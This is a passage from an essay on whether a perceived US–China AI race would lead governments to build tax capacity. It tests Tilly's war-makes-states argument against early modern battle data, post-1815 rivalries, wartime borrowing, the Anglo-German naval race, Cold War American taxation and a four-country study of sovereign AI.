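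Consider one of two equally matched rulers deciding whether to raise one more ducat a year. In peace the ruler would enjoy 2 ducats over the two periods. In war, the army consumes the first ducat, and the enemy has an even chance of taking the second. That is an expected loss of 1.5 ducats. In return, the extra revenue improves the ruler's chance of capturing both treasuries, which turns out to be worth λ/2 ducats. The risk of war therefore encourages the ruler to build up taxation only if λ/2 is greater than 1.5, or λ is greater than 3. If θ is the probability of war, each ruler's revenue is

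R = (1/c) × [1 + θ(λ − 3)/4]

The table applies these formulas to a 50 per cent risk of war. The numbers are an illustration and not the authors' own.

| λ | Chance that a ruler with twice the rival's revenue wins | Effect of the war risk on the revenue of two equally matched rulers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 37.5% lower |
| 1 | 67% | 25% lower |
| 3 | 89% | No change |
| 5 | 97% | 25% higher |

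This condition is hard to meet. Even if doubling its revenue gave a country a two-in-three chance of victory, the threat would discourage both rulers from investing in taxation, because a full treasury would mainly make them more attractive targets.

The exact threshold deserves only limited weight. Above λ = 1 the model may have no stable outcome, or several, so Gennaioli and Voth use a linear version of the contest to study high values. In that version, a threat raises a country's revenue only if λ, now on a different scale, is greater than three-quarters of c, so the threshold is higher for a divided country. When money matters little in war, a threat discourages both rulers from investing in taxation. When it matters somewhat more, the cohesive country builds up its taxation while the divided one cuts back, and when it matters a lot, both build.

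If a divided country is also less effective on the battlefield, its ruler may collect less tax than before as money becomes more important in war, because the chance of catching up no longer justifies fighting the magnates. Gennaioli and Voth describe such states as rationally dropping out of the competition. Their clearest historical case is Poland, where the assembly of nobles could pass reforms only unanimously and revenue fell from half of England's in 1500 to 5 per cent in 1780. Prussia, by contrast, more than doubled tax collection in Silesia after conquering it, by using salaried officials and suppressing the local estates.

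The two models disagree mainly because they treat the rival differently. In Besley and Persson's model, a dollar of defence is worth the same however much the enemy spends, and the enemy can't seize the treasury. They assume that money buys security, whereas Gennaioli and Voth let its effect on security vary.

### The evidence from 374 battles

Gennaioli and Voth compared the revenues of the two sides in 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800 to find out whether money came to matter more. Before 1650, the richer side won less than half the time, and being much richer was no better than being slightly richer. After 1650, the richer side won more often, and its chances rose with the size of its advantage.

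Their regressions, which account for differences in population, are less conclusive. They cover 257 battles, only 38 of them before 1650. Across the whole period, a one-standard-deviation increase in the richer side's advantage raises its chance of winning from about 55 to 63 per cent. The estimated effect of revenue is 0.45 before 1650 and 0.62 afterwards. The authors call the later figure highly significant, but it is significant only at the 10 per cent level, the loosest conventional threshold. The gap between the two figures is also much smaller than the margin of error on either. The results are consistent with money becoming more important after 1650, but they do not establish it.

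The second part of the test measures tax pressure, meaning revenue per person as a multiple of a day's urban wage. Between 1500 and the 1780s, it rose from 1.5 to 15.5 in England but fell from 1.7 to 1.5 in the Ottoman Empire. The paper then classifies states as cohesive or divided according to their size, their ethnic mix and how many separate states had existed on their territory in 1300.

Before 1650, tax pressure fell from one fifty-year period to the next in 12.5 per cent of cases among divided states and in none among cohesive ones. After 1650, it fell in 33 per cent of cases among divided states and 12.5 per cent among cohesive ones. One would expect this if divided states were dropping out, though the percentages are based on a handful of cases.

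A further comparison bears more directly on whether threats can discourage taxation. It covers periods when a state's neighbours were often at war, which should have made its ruler more afraid of war. Before 1650, tax pressure in such periods grew more slowly than average in both cohesive and divided states. After 1650, it grew slightly faster than average in cohesive states and much more slowly in divided ones. Gennaioli and Voth's model predicts the pattern before 1650, which Besley and Persson's does not obviously explain.

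The tax regressions support the idea that states diverged, but give less support to the idea that divided states gave up. As money became more important in battle, tax pressure rose on average in both kinds of state, but about two and a half times as much in cohesive ones. These results use only 53 observations, and Gennaioli and Voth say they set out to check whether the correlations fit their theory, not to identify causes.

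They also caution against applying the results to later periods. After the French Revolution, success in war depended more on mass armies, and a state that could conscript many of its citizens had an advantage that tax revenue alone did not provide.

### The conditions for a threat to build taxation

Between them, the two models suggest four conditions under which a threat would lead a government to build up its taxation.

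A threat leads a government to invest in taxation only if the government expects the threat to last. A tax system takes time to build, so it is little help against a danger that will pass or do its damage before the new revenue arrives. A severe emergency encourages this investment only if it also convinces leaders that they will need money for years.

In Besley and Persson's model, the main political groups must also share an interest in what the money would buy. Rulers in Gennaioli and Voth's model invest without that shared interest because they expect to capture a rival's revenue for themselves. An elected government in an AI race does not expect such a gain, so Besley and Persson's condition is probably the relevant one. Politicians who expect to lose the next election would then support the investment only if they believed their opponents would spend the money on something both sides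 want.

Public revenue also has to make a large difference to who wins. An expensive contest may not meet this condition, since private companies may pay for most of it, as they have so far in AI. If the leading country would stay ahead however much tax its government collected, the government would have little reason to accept the political damage of raising taxes.

Finally, the country has to be cohesive enough for the government to overcome opposition to taxation. The magnates in Gennaioli and Voth's model represent any domestic group powerful enough to obstruct central control of taxes, which today might include large companies and regional governments. If such groups are strong, a fiercer race could lead a government to give up on raising more revenue and look for other ways to compete.

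*Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* cites other scholars who argue that rivalry strengthens states only if they already have fairly high capacity, or if dense population makes losing territory worse than fighting for it. The United States and China easily meet the capacity condition. The territory condition is harder to apply to AI, because a country can fall behind in AI without losing territory.

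## What rivalry has done to taxes since 1815

An AI race would be a rivalry between states that already collect taxes well, and most of it would probably take place without fighting. Such rivalries were rare in early modern Europe but more common in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, when governments also kept good enough accounts for researchers to follow the same countries from year to year.

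### Wars that raised little revenue

In the nineteenth century, wars seldom left governments with more money. Goenaga, Sabaté and Teorell (2022), in *The state does not live by warfare alone*, compared central government revenue, as a share of national income, in 27 European and American countries from 1816 to 1913. Their data include 251 armed conflicts, including colonial campaigns and civil wars. They tested whether countries that had fought in the previous five years collected more, allowing for permanent differences between countries and for changes that affected all of them in a given year.

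Without those allowances, revenue was higher in the countries and decades with more war. The relationship disappeared when the researchers compared each country with its own past. Any revenue gain consistent with their results is less than half a percentage point of national income. This casts doubt on how much one can infer from Besley and Persson's correlation between past wars and present taxes, which comes from comparing different countries.

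But revenue was higher after very deadly wars, by about 0.8 percentage points for every 100,000 soldiers a country lost in battle. The average war killed fewer than 9,000, which by the same estimate would add less than a tenth of a point. The effect is also no longer statistically significant without four exceptional conflicts: the American Civil War, the Franco-Prussian War, the War of the Triple Alliance in South America and Colombia's Thousand Days' War.

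Goenaga and colleagues argue that a war pushes a government to raise revenue only if it needs more resources than it already controls. After 1815 the European powers rarely fought each other. Most of their wars were against much weaker opponents overseas, whom they could defeat with the troops and money they already had. The weaker side also had little reason to expand taxation, since no amount it could realistically raise would have changed the outcome.

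The study lacks revenue ratios for Prussia, Austria-Hungary and Russia, where Tilly's argument should hold well. The authors checked cruder figures for these countries and saw no sign that the gap had biased the result. They followed revenue for only five or ten years after a war, and they acknowledge that military competition may have led to reforms that raised little at the time but helped states tax heavily after 1914. Their method also removes any effect shared by all countries in the same year, so it would partly miss the effect of an arms race that most countries had joined.

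Once the analysis includes the twentieth century, international wars are associated with substantially higher taxes. By then most states had modern armies, and a war between two states was far more likely to cost more than either could pay from existing revenue.

### Rivalry without battle

A rivalry can keep a government preparing for war for decades, even if war never comes. Thies (2005), in *War, Rivalry, and State Building in Latin America*, used this point to defend Tilly's theory in Latin America, where it had seemed to fail, and argued that researchers should study lasting rivalries as well as wars. He was replying to Centeno (1997), who had argued in *Blood and debt* that war did not make states there because it came before rulers had established their authority and formed ties with social groups that could support them.

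Thies found that wars between states had no significant effect on how much South American governments collected in taxes in the twentieth century. Civil wars reduced the amount, while long-running rivalries with other states increased it. He reported similar results for Central America and for sub-Saharan Africa between 1975 and 2000. These results lend some support to the inference about AI, because the effect of rivalry did not depend on battle.

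But causation could run the other way, since a state that collects more tax can afford to keep up a rivalry that a poorer one would have to abandon. In *Domestic Processes, External Threats, and Latin American State-Building*, Thies (2022) later tested several explanations against each other. Some versions of bellicist theory held up, but so did an explanation based on the dominance of one large city. Goenaga and colleagues found no significant relationship between rivalry and revenue in the nineteenth century.

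Researchers also disagree about whether the outcome of a war matters more than the war itself. In the Cambridge Blog's *Beyond colonialism* (2025), Schenoni reports that Latin American countries that lost wars had weaker states for more than two decades afterwards. Goenaga and colleagues repeated his analysis and concluded that the result depended on unconventional modelling decisions.

In *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation*, Goenaga and Alexander von Hagen-Jamar found that the strength of a country's rivals had little effect on its taxes before the Second World War. After 1945, the effect depended on who the country's allies were and how it was governed. The paper uses yearly tax data from 1820 to 2006 and measures the strength of rivals and allies with an index of population, steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending.

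Their estimates imply that in a full democracy without allies, rivals holding 10 per cent of the world's military capability were associated with about $290 more tax per person a year, in 1990 international dollars. If the democracy had allies holding 40 per cent, rivals of the same strength were associated with about $120 less. In a full autocracy with equally strong allies, they were associated with about $460 more.

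Goenaga and von Hagen-Jamar's explanation is that democracies could leave part of their defence to their allies, and voters then demanded lower taxes. Autocrats with powerful protectors could take more from their subjects and keep it. In the long run, they argue, democracies spent their savings on schools, health care and welfare, and taxes rose to pay for these programmes as they grew. If they are right, rivalry contributed to high taxes only indirectly and after a long delay.

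They did not test this second stage, and they call all their results "preliminary and uncertain". Their theory predicted that rivalry would have no effect after 1945 on states without allies, but the estimate for democracies is positive, though imprecise. The contrast between democracies and autocracies with strong allies is firmer, because it remains statistically significant with more cautious standard errors and when they measure taxes as a share of national income.

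The newest evidence fits Tilly's theory better. Marzian and Trebesch (2025), in *Guns and butter*, identified 114 booms in military spending in 20 countries between 1870 and 2022, some in wartime and some in peacetime. Governments paid for the wartime booms mainly by borrowing and for the smaller peacetime ones with a more even mix of debt and taxes. They rarely cut social spending to pay for either. Tax rates and revenue stayed higher for 15 years or more because governments did not reverse the increases when the booms ended.

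According to *Rearming for deterrence and war* (2025), the Kiel Institute's summary of the study, tax revenue was still 20 to 30 per cent above its original level more than a decade after rearmament began, and top income tax rates were about 15 percentage points higher. Tax increases were smaller when a country rearmed under threat without going to war, but they still often changed the tax system noticeably. Even neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland raised taxes to arm themselves during the world wars.

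The averages cover both wars and peacetime build-ups, so an arms race alone would probably have a smaller effect. Taxes also rose in rich countries during the twentieth century as governments took on pensions and health care, so some of the increase would have happened without rivalry.

These findings can be reconciled with those for the nineteenth century because the studies chose different kinds of cases. Goenaga and colleagues studied wars, most of which were cheap. Marzian and Trebesch studied jumps in military spending, so all their cases were expensive. Taxes seem to rise because of the expense, whether or not anyone fights. Marzian and Trebesch's earlier policy brief, *How to finance Europe's military buildup?*, puts the average build-up outside the world wars at about 1.5 per cent of national income, reached over five years. For an economy of $30 trillion, that is $450 billion a year.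 If a government's own spending on an AI race stayed far below this, the historical pattern would give little reason to expect higher taxes.

### Taxes or loans

*Central banks at war* (Poast 2015) cites a finding that 93 per cent of states have borrowed to meet at least some of the cost of war. Borrowing greatly reduces how much a government must raise in taxes at once. A government that needs $500 billion for weapons can raise it all in taxes this year, or borrow it at 4 per cent and pay $20 billion a year in interest.

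Whether the loan leads to better taxation depends on how the government eventually deals with it. In *War, International Finance, and Fiscal Capacity in the Long Run*, Queralt (2019) compared wars funded by taxes with wars funded by foreign loans, using conflicts around the world since 1816. To tax for a war, a government has to find out what people own and check that they pay, and it keeps these abilities afterwards. It may also have to share power with taxpayers, who have more to gain from paying once they have a say in spending, so heavy taxation can continue after the war.

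A foreign loan can have much the same effect if the government repays it, because repayment requires taxes. But many nineteenth-century borrowers defaulted. If the lenders then forgave the debt or accepted something other than tax revenue, such as the right to run a railway, the government had fought its war without improving its tax system. Queralt concludes that the growth of international lending in the nineteenth century weakened the link between war and state building.

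In Queralt's data, nineteenth-century wars are associated with higher taxes today only if the country fought them when it could not borrow abroad. Goenaga and colleagues found a similar pattern in revenue at the time, but the gains faded soon after the war. Queralt argues that a short-lived rise in revenue can still affect taxes a century later if it changed how the country was governed, though many other events in between could also have affected them.

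The United States today is unlikely to default and surrender assets such as railways to its creditors, so Queralt's mechanism applies to it only in part. His first point still applies: a government that can borrow cheaply can put off improving its tax system, perhaps for decades.

Taxes can also make borrowing easier, as they did in the American Civil War. Kreps and Rao (2021), in *The Modern State*, write that the income tax of 1861 reassured the Union's lenders, and that the Union created a revenue service to collect its taxes. The Confederacy relied much more on debt and printing money, and prices there had risen by 9,000 per cent by the end of the war.

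The Union's income tax expired in 1872, and a permanent one came only in 1913. Similarly, Britain's Parliament abolished Pitt's wartime income tax in 1816, the year after Waterloo, and Robert Peel brought it back in 1842, in peacetime, to close a budget deficit and cut tariffs. The ratchet effect failed for this tax in both countries. Wartime experience had shown that an income tax was workable, but peacetime governments had to decide to reintroduce it.

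### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

The world wars had a much stronger effect on taxation, perhaps partly because of how governments raised armies. Kreps and Rao summarise research by the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, who compared countries that fought in the First World War with those that stayed out and found that taxes became far more progressive in the countries that fought. Britain, for example, raised its top rate from 8 to 50 per cent.

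Scheve and Stasavage attribute this to mass conscription more than to war itself. When a government forces millions of young men to risk their lives, voters come to think it fair to tax the rich heavily. Campaigners called such taxes the conscription of wealth. A war that a small professional army can fight does not create the same sense that the rich owe more in tax.

The effect of conscription is hard to separate from the cost of the war, since the countries that conscripted millions also had to feed and arm them. Governments have taxed the rich heavily for other reasons too. The top American income tax rate rose from 63 per cent in 1935 to 79 per cent by 1937, under the New Deal and well before the United States entered the Second World War. But if Scheve and Stasavage are even partly right, governments in an AI race would lack one of the strongest arguments that past governments had for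 taxing the rich, because the race requires chips, electricity and a fairly small number of engineers, but no conscripts.

### The naval race between Britain and Germany

Britain and Germany competed to build battleships for years before they went to war in 1914. Both were rich and had competent officials, but their central governments paid for the race in quite different ways.

In early 1909 many people in Britain feared that Germany's navy was about to catch up with theirs, and the government eventually ordered eight of the new dreadnought battleships in a single year. The navy's budget rose from about £32 million in 1908–09 to more than £51 million in 1914–15. In 1909 the chancellor, David Lloyd George, calculated that existing tax rates would leave the government about £16 million short in the coming year.

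His budget of 1909 raised inheritance taxes and the income tax on higher incomes, introduced a super-tax on incomes above £5,000, and created new taxes on land. The House of Lords rejected it, and it became law only in April 1910, after a general election. The super-tax added to fiscal capacity because those who owed it had to declare their total income from all sources. It lasted until 1973, later under the name surtax. The land taxes required officials to value all the land in the country, cost more to administer than they raised, and ended in 1920.

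The naval race was one cause of the budget, but probably not the main one. The new old-age pensions accounted for roughly half of the £16 million gap, and higher naval spending for about £3 million. Lloyd George wanted to tax the wealthy and landowners anyway. The race increased the shortfall and made it harder for his opponents, who were demanding more battleships, to argue for lower spending.

Germany's central government was in a weaker position because it relied mainly on customs duties, taxes on consumption and contributions from the German states, which kept income tax for themselves. Prussia, the largest state, had a modern and productive income tax, but the central government could not use it to build the fleet. The central government's debt roughly doubled between 1900 and 1910, from about 2.3 to 4.9 billion marks, though the navy was not the only reason.

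In 1909 the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, asked for about 500 million marks a year in new revenue, including a tax on what children and spouses inherited. Conservatives and the Catholic Centre Party defeated that tax, and Bülow resigned. Parliament mostly taxed consumption and business transactions instead. It agreed to a one-off wealth levy of about a billion marks and a new tax on increases in wealth only in 1913, when the Balkan Wars had made a land war seem more likely and the army wanted a large expansion.

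Much of the difference came from which level of government had the power to tax income. Britain's central government could add a higher rate to an income tax it had collected for nearly seventy years, whereas Germany's had to win a constitutional argument before it could tax the same kind of income. Two countries are weak evidence, but the contrast fits Karaman and Pamuk's finding that domestic politics determined how rivalry affected taxes.

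The European Union is somewhat like imperial Germany, because its member states keep most of the power to tax. The Kiel Institute's *Joint defense bonds strengthen Europe's security for tomorrow* (2026) describes a proposal for Europe to borrow, as Germany did, by issuing around €2 trillion of joint bonds over ten years to invest in AI, cyber defence and satellites.

### The Cold War in the United States

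At the start of the Cold War, Americans agreed to pay for it in taxes. Kreps and Rao say that taxes covered the entire cost of the Korean War, a larger share than for any other war in US history. In August 1950, two months after the war began, 70 per cent of Americans said in a Gallup poll that they would pay more tax for military operations.

US military spending rose from about 5 per cent of national income in 1950 to about 14 per cent in 1953, much of it for a general build-up against the Soviet Union rather than for Korea. Federal revenue rose from about 14 to more than 18 per cent, then averaged about 17 per cent for the rest of the decade, which is consistent with the ratchet effect. The government could collect much more by raising rates, without a new kind of tax office, because employers had been withholding income tax from wages since 1943.

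The willingness to pay higher taxes faded before the Korean War ended. Once the fighting had become a stalemate with no clear aim, Congress rejected President Truman's requests for further increases. In January 1952, while American soldiers were still fighting, one member said that any new tax proposals would get a cold reception "barring a war". Truman had avoided calling the conflict a war.

Lyndon Johnson concluded that a war tax would endanger his social programmes by starting a debate in Congress about what the country could afford. He put off a significant tax for the Vietnam War until 1968, when he introduced a 10 per cent surcharge. According to Kreps and Rao, no president has imposed a war tax since.

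By the 1980s the United States was borrowing to fund its arms race. Military spending rose from about 5 per cent of national income in 1980 to about 6 per cent in 1986, while President Reagan warned that the Soviet Union was ahead. Yet Congress cut income tax in 1981, lowering the top rate from 70 to 50 per cent, and then to 28 per cent in 1986. The deficit reached about 6 per cent of national income in 1983, and federal debt held by the public rose from about 25 per cent of national income in 1981 to about 40 per cent in 1989.

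Weapons spending, the tax cuts and a deep recession all contributed to that debt, though Congress reversed some of the cuts from 1982 onward. Leaders who took the Soviet threat very seriously still chose to cut taxes, which counts against the idea that a perceived arms race builds up taxation. *Defense Spending and Redistribution Across Booms and Busts* (Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano, 2025) finds a common pattern in the United States after 1945. When military spending rose during a downturn, payments to households tended to rise as well, and the government typically borrowed to cover them.

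Granese and colleagues also found that when military spending fell in good times, payments to households rose and stayed higher, funded by economic growth. Money once spent on the military could therefore go to civilian programmes. The programmes that gained had millions of beneficiaries who voted.

The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq continued the trend. In 2009, three Democrats in the House of Representatives proposed an income surtax to pay for sending more troops to Afghanistan. They argued that only military families had made any sacrifice so far. Members of both parties opposed the surtax, and it did not pass.

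Kreps and Rao think politicians avoid war taxes because voters notice them. Adam Smith recommended such taxes in 1776 for the same reason, since he wanted people to feel the cost of a war and want it to end. In the Second World War, voters accepted the cost because they thought the country's survival was at stake. In May 1967, by contrast, nearly half of Americans said they had no clear idea what the Vietnam War was about. Kreps and Rao describe Western states as strong in theory and weak in practice, able to collect enormous sums but unable to persuade the public to pay.

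Their evidence is from one country, and they point out that members of Congress in 2009 had little direct evidence that voters opposed the surtax. Unemployment was also about 10 per cent that autumn, which made it a bad time to raise taxes. Still, Congress has used war taxes less and less since 1950, in hot and cold wars and under both parties. To tax for an AI race, an American government would have to revive a practice that ended in 1968.

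### Which rivalries left fiscal capacity behind

Of the features that varied between these rivalries, cost is the best guide to whether taxes rose, and hostility is a poor one. European powers fought dozens of colonial wars in the nineteenth century with their existing revenue, while neutral Sweden had to raise taxes because arming itself was expensive.

Even a very costly rivalry did not lead to higher taxes if the government could easily borrow or rely on an ally. Governments that did raise taxes usually had the legal power to tax the country's wealth and a public that believed the danger was grave. Germany's central government lacked that legal power in 1909, and by 1952, under Truman, the American public no longer believed the danger was grave.

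The tax increases seem to have lasted longest where they also paid for something people wanted in peacetime. Britain's super-tax, for example, helped fund pensions as well as battleships. Where war was the only justification for a tax, as with the first British and American income taxes, legislators ended it within a few years of the peace.

Most of these increases came from higher rates, and only a few made governments better at assessing and collecting tax. The Union created a revenue service, Britain's super-tax required the rich to declare their whole income, and the United States began withholding tax from wages in 1943. Each government wanted to tax income that its existing methods could not reach well enough. States that already tax wages and profits efficiently would probably raise any extra revenue for an AI race by increasing existing rates, unless they decided to tax something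 they cannot yet measure well, such as the use of computing power.

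## Whether a perceived AI race is the kind of threat the argument needs

The rivalries that raised taxes after 1815 mostly involved armies and fleets that could invade a country or blockade its ports. Falling behind in AI is a vaguer danger. Leaders may exaggerate it, and even if they don't, it threatens a country's territory only indirectly. Tilly's argument may require the danger to be real, territorial, or both.

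### Dangers that governments exaggerate or create

In Tilly's comparison, racketeers charge for protection from a danger they create. A legitimate protector also charges, but has little control over whether the danger appears.

An arms race blurs this distinction because each government's preparations are the danger that the other cites. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced a strategy for an "AI-first" fighting force. Niall Ferguson thinks press reports exaggerated AI's role in America's war with Iran but almost certainly frightened America's adversaries anyway. Chen Yixin, China's head of state security, has called for special protection of the country's strategic assets. Beijing can truthfully cite American plans to justify its own spending, which Washington can then cite just as truthfully to justify its own.

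People's belief in a threat is enough to justify a tax, whether or not the threat is real. Tilly observed that a hellfire preacher collects contributions only to the extent that parishioners believe his predictions.

Whether the race is real makes a large difference to selection, the process by which states that fail to raise enough money for war disappear. Suppose two governments believe they are in an AI race, and one builds a better tax system while the other borrows heavily and wastes the money. If the race is real and deadly, the second state eventually falls and the first remains, but if the race is imaginary, both survive. An imagined race can therefore give governments a reason to build fiscal capacity, but it can't eliminate those that choose an easier response.

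After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, for example, many American politicians came to believe that the Soviets were ahead in long-range missiles. The rivalry was real, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead. By then the fear had led Congress to create NASA and pay for science teaching, but not to pass a major tax increase.

In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) compare the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a language model in January 2025 with Sputnik. Within days of the release, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". Liu and Widder think people have been too preoccupied with who is winning the race to ask how real it is.

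### Whether the race is real

Whether the AI race is real depends on what "real" means. The two governments may be trying to get ahead of each other even if winning would not give either one decisive power over the other. Even if it would, the losing state could still survive.

There is good evidence that the United States and China are competing, though perhaps for different things. Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen specialists for *How China Thinks About AI*. One of them, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said that China's leaders care far more about AI than any other technology, but that Xi Jinping sees it mainly as a way to improve many industries. American debate is much more about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that outperforms human experts across fields. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also describes Chinese developers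 as racing along other lines, due partly to industry constraints and partly to Beijing's priorities.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economic think tank, disagrees in part. He told Thompson that Chinese companies are more committed to AGI than most people believe, and noted that DeepSeek and its competitor Moonshot both name it as their goal. But these companies' goals are weak evidence of what the Chinese government would raise taxes to pay for.

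Chinese state media reject the idea of a race. After the September summit between Trump and Xi, Liang (2026) asked in the *Beijing Review* article *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* whether the leading powers could compete without their rivalry becoming a "permanent confrontation". The two presidents were due to discuss AI again in Shenzhen in November. But talks are weak evidence against a race, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms limits while still building missiles.

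It is much less certain that the winner would gain decisive power. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has said that if America doesn't win in AI, "it's game over". As Sheehan summarises this view, a superintelligent Chinese system could disable America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and leave the country permanently subservient. Sheehan doubts this, and says nuclear security specialists find it very hard to accept.

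Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, makes a similar criticism of Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who has argued that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination when factories, energy, allies and logistics also matter.

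The length of the lead matters too. According to Niall Ferguson, Anthropic expected others to match Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, within six to 18 months. He compares the present with 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. The United States did not use that monopoly of about four years to eliminate the Soviet Union. A country with a lead of a few months would be even less likely to eliminate a rival, unless its AI were far more powerful than the bomb or its government were far more willing to use it.

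The case for a real military race is stronger if the race includes weapons as well as models. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Charles Ferguson (2026) argues that AI is becoming central to military power, and points to Ukraine, where drones now cause 70 to 80 per cent of Russian casualties. He expects superpowers to need investments on the scale of the Cold War nuclear programmes. He argues that military power depends on drone factories, training data from real battles and the political ability to reform an army, as well as on AI.

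If he is right, an AI race could look fairly similar to past arms races, with governments buying enormous numbers of weapons. The American government is not yet planning purchases on that scale. Its December 2025 plan aimed for 300,000 military drones by 2027, while Ukraine expects to make ten million in 2026 alone.

The competition is therefore real, but the claim that it will give one side decisive power is unproven, and few people expect the loser's state to disappear. So the incentive mechanism still largely applies, but the selection mechanism mostly does not. Talk of a race can also do harm even if no race exists, because a government that believes in one could weaken regulation in response. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, and lists cutting corners on safety and governance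 among the dangers.

### A direct test in four countries

Wang's study of sovereign AI looked directly for the effects of perceiving a threat. Wang proposed that leaders agree that foreign competition in AI threatens their country's security or prosperity, reassess what the state can do, and create the agencies and programmes that the competition seems to require. Wang divided the resulting state capacity into four types and rated each country on them.

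| Capacity | What it allows a state to do | United States | France | Brazil | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive | Direct companies and agencies by non-market means, such as export bans | Very strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Extractive | Mobilise capital, data and materials for AI | Very strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Delivery | Coordinate different groups and provide research networks and training | Very strong | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
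| Informational | Collect and analyse what policymakers need to know | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |

The ratings roughly follow how threatened each country's leaders felt. The United States has officially called China a "strategic competitor" since 2017. Singapore's government described AI as a matter of national survival, although traditional theories predict that such a small state will stay neutral or hedge. French leaders worried about American and Chinese dominance but did not single out a rival. Brazil has no significant rival, and its government first officially linked AI to national sovereignty in 2024.

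Wang chose only countries whose capacities had grown, so a stronger test would add a country whose leaders perceived a race but built little capacity, and another that built a lot without perceiving a race. The differences among the four countries are still informative, but wealth and an existing technology industry could explain much of the gap between the United States and Brazil. The study also leaves out China, the other main competitor.

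Another problem is that Wang's measures of perceived rivalry and state building overlap. One of the study's three criteria for judging state building is official documents and statements that reflect leaders' perceptions of competition. A government that talks a lot about the race may therefore score higher on both, even if it has built little.

The extractive ratings matter most for Tilly's argument, but they have the weakest support. Wang concedes that direct extraction of resources from American society "remains limited". The "very strong" rating rests largely on Stargate, a $500 billion project by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX. Wang describes the project as led by the state and carried out by companies, but its money comes mainly from private investors. The other American examples are research programmes, which spend public money rather than raise it through taxes.

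Counting such projects also makes the ranking unreliable. Stargate equals about 1.7 per cent of American national income. Wang's comparison counts just over €10 billion for France, about 0.3 per cent of its national income. But the study also mentions a €109 billion investment plan that President Macron presented as France's Stargate. If Wang had counted that plan as well, France would reach nearly 4 per cent, more than twice the American figure.

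The study is better evidence that perceived rivalry leads governments to use their power to order and prohibit. Between 2022 and 2024, the United States imposed increasingly systematic controls on exports of advanced chips to China. An export ban requires officials who understand chips and can trace shipments, but it requires little revenue, whereas early modern kings could seldom weaken a rival for so little money.

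Informational capacity, which is closest to what a regulator needs, received the same rating in all four countries. For example, France set up an institute to evaluate AI models, and Brazil set up a national centre for algorithmic transparency. Brazil was under the least pressure from the race but scored as well as the United States. Wang attributes this partly to the low cost of this kind of work. If the ratings are right, governments may build this capacity without feeling threatened by a rival.

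### What territory did in Tilly's argument

A perceived race could also differ from war because it is not mainly about land. *External Threats, Capacity, and Repression* treats a country as under external threat when another state has become more likely to violate its sovereignty. An invasion fits this definition, but a rival's better language model fits only if the rival can use it to coerce the country.

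Land had four roles in the process Tilly described. A ruler who lost enough of it lost the state. It defined the area where a ruler could find people and tax them. Defending it required public armies and fortresses, which cost money. And everyone who lived on it had some interest in keeping foreign armies out. An AI race might preserve only some of these roles, depending on which part of the industry is under threat.

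A country could lose at least three things to a rival. Spies could copy a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which let anyone with enough computing power run the model. A missile could destroy a data centre. China could take control of the factories in Taiwan that make nearly all of the world's most advanced chips.

None of these losses would end the American state. If a spy copied a company's model weights, the company would still have them, and the country would lose part of its lead but none of its population or tax base. A destroyed data centre would be expensive to replace, as a destroyed refinery would be. Losing access to Taiwanese chips would be much worse, because America's advantage in computing power depends on them, but the government could still pass laws and collect taxes. For Taiwan, however, losing the factories to an invasion would probably mean losing its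 independence. Its territory is at stake, as a small principality's was when it had a larger neighbour.

The assumption that a state can tax what is inside its perimeter holds up better. A data centre is easier to tax than a peasant's harvest because it can't be moved or hidden, and its heavy electricity use makes it easy to find, though its owner can still choose another country before construction starts. Model weights can be sent abroad in hours, and Charles Ferguson points out that thousands of open models are already available to anyone. But a company that sells access to a model usually has offices, customers and bank accounts that a tax authority can reach. The Taiwanese chip factories are outside America's perimeter, so Washington can charge duty only when the chips, or products containing them, arrive in America.

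China could even use the power to tax to take Taiwan. Niall Ferguson describes a scenario in which Beijing, instead of invading, claims the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenges the United States to resist. This fits Tilly's view that lords fought to extend the perimeter they controlled partly because it increased what they could collect.

States do less to defend AI than they did to defend land. Companies pay for most of the security that protects their model weights, with some help from government agencies against foreign spies. They also guard their own data centres, though only a state can defend these against missiles. Taiwan's chip factories depend on Taiwan's armed forces and perhaps on the US Navy. The most expensive public defence in an AI race could therefore be the conventional defence of Taiwan with ships and missiles, which legislators would probably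 treat as ordinary military spending.

How widely the benefits of protection are shared depends on the threat. A lead in AI benefits developers and their shareholders first, and many Americans do not think it benefits them. Niall Ferguson cites a poll in which 76 per cent said AI needs regulation, and reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects, worth $156 billion, in 2025. Protection against an AI-assisted attack on the payments system, or against a biological weapon, would benefit nearly everyone. In Besley and Persson's terms, such protection is a common interest, which makes it easier for opposing parties to agree on taxes to fund it.

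### The maritime powers

According to Tilly's essay, the argument does not require a contest over land. "The word 'territory' should not mislead us," he wrote, because until the eighteenth century the greatest powers were maritime states. He cited the historian Fernand Braudel's list of leading powers, which runs from Venice and Genoa through Antwerp, Amsterdam and London to New York. Brandenburg-Prussia was a partial exception, and Tilly thought land-bound states such as Russia and China had reached the top only in his own time.

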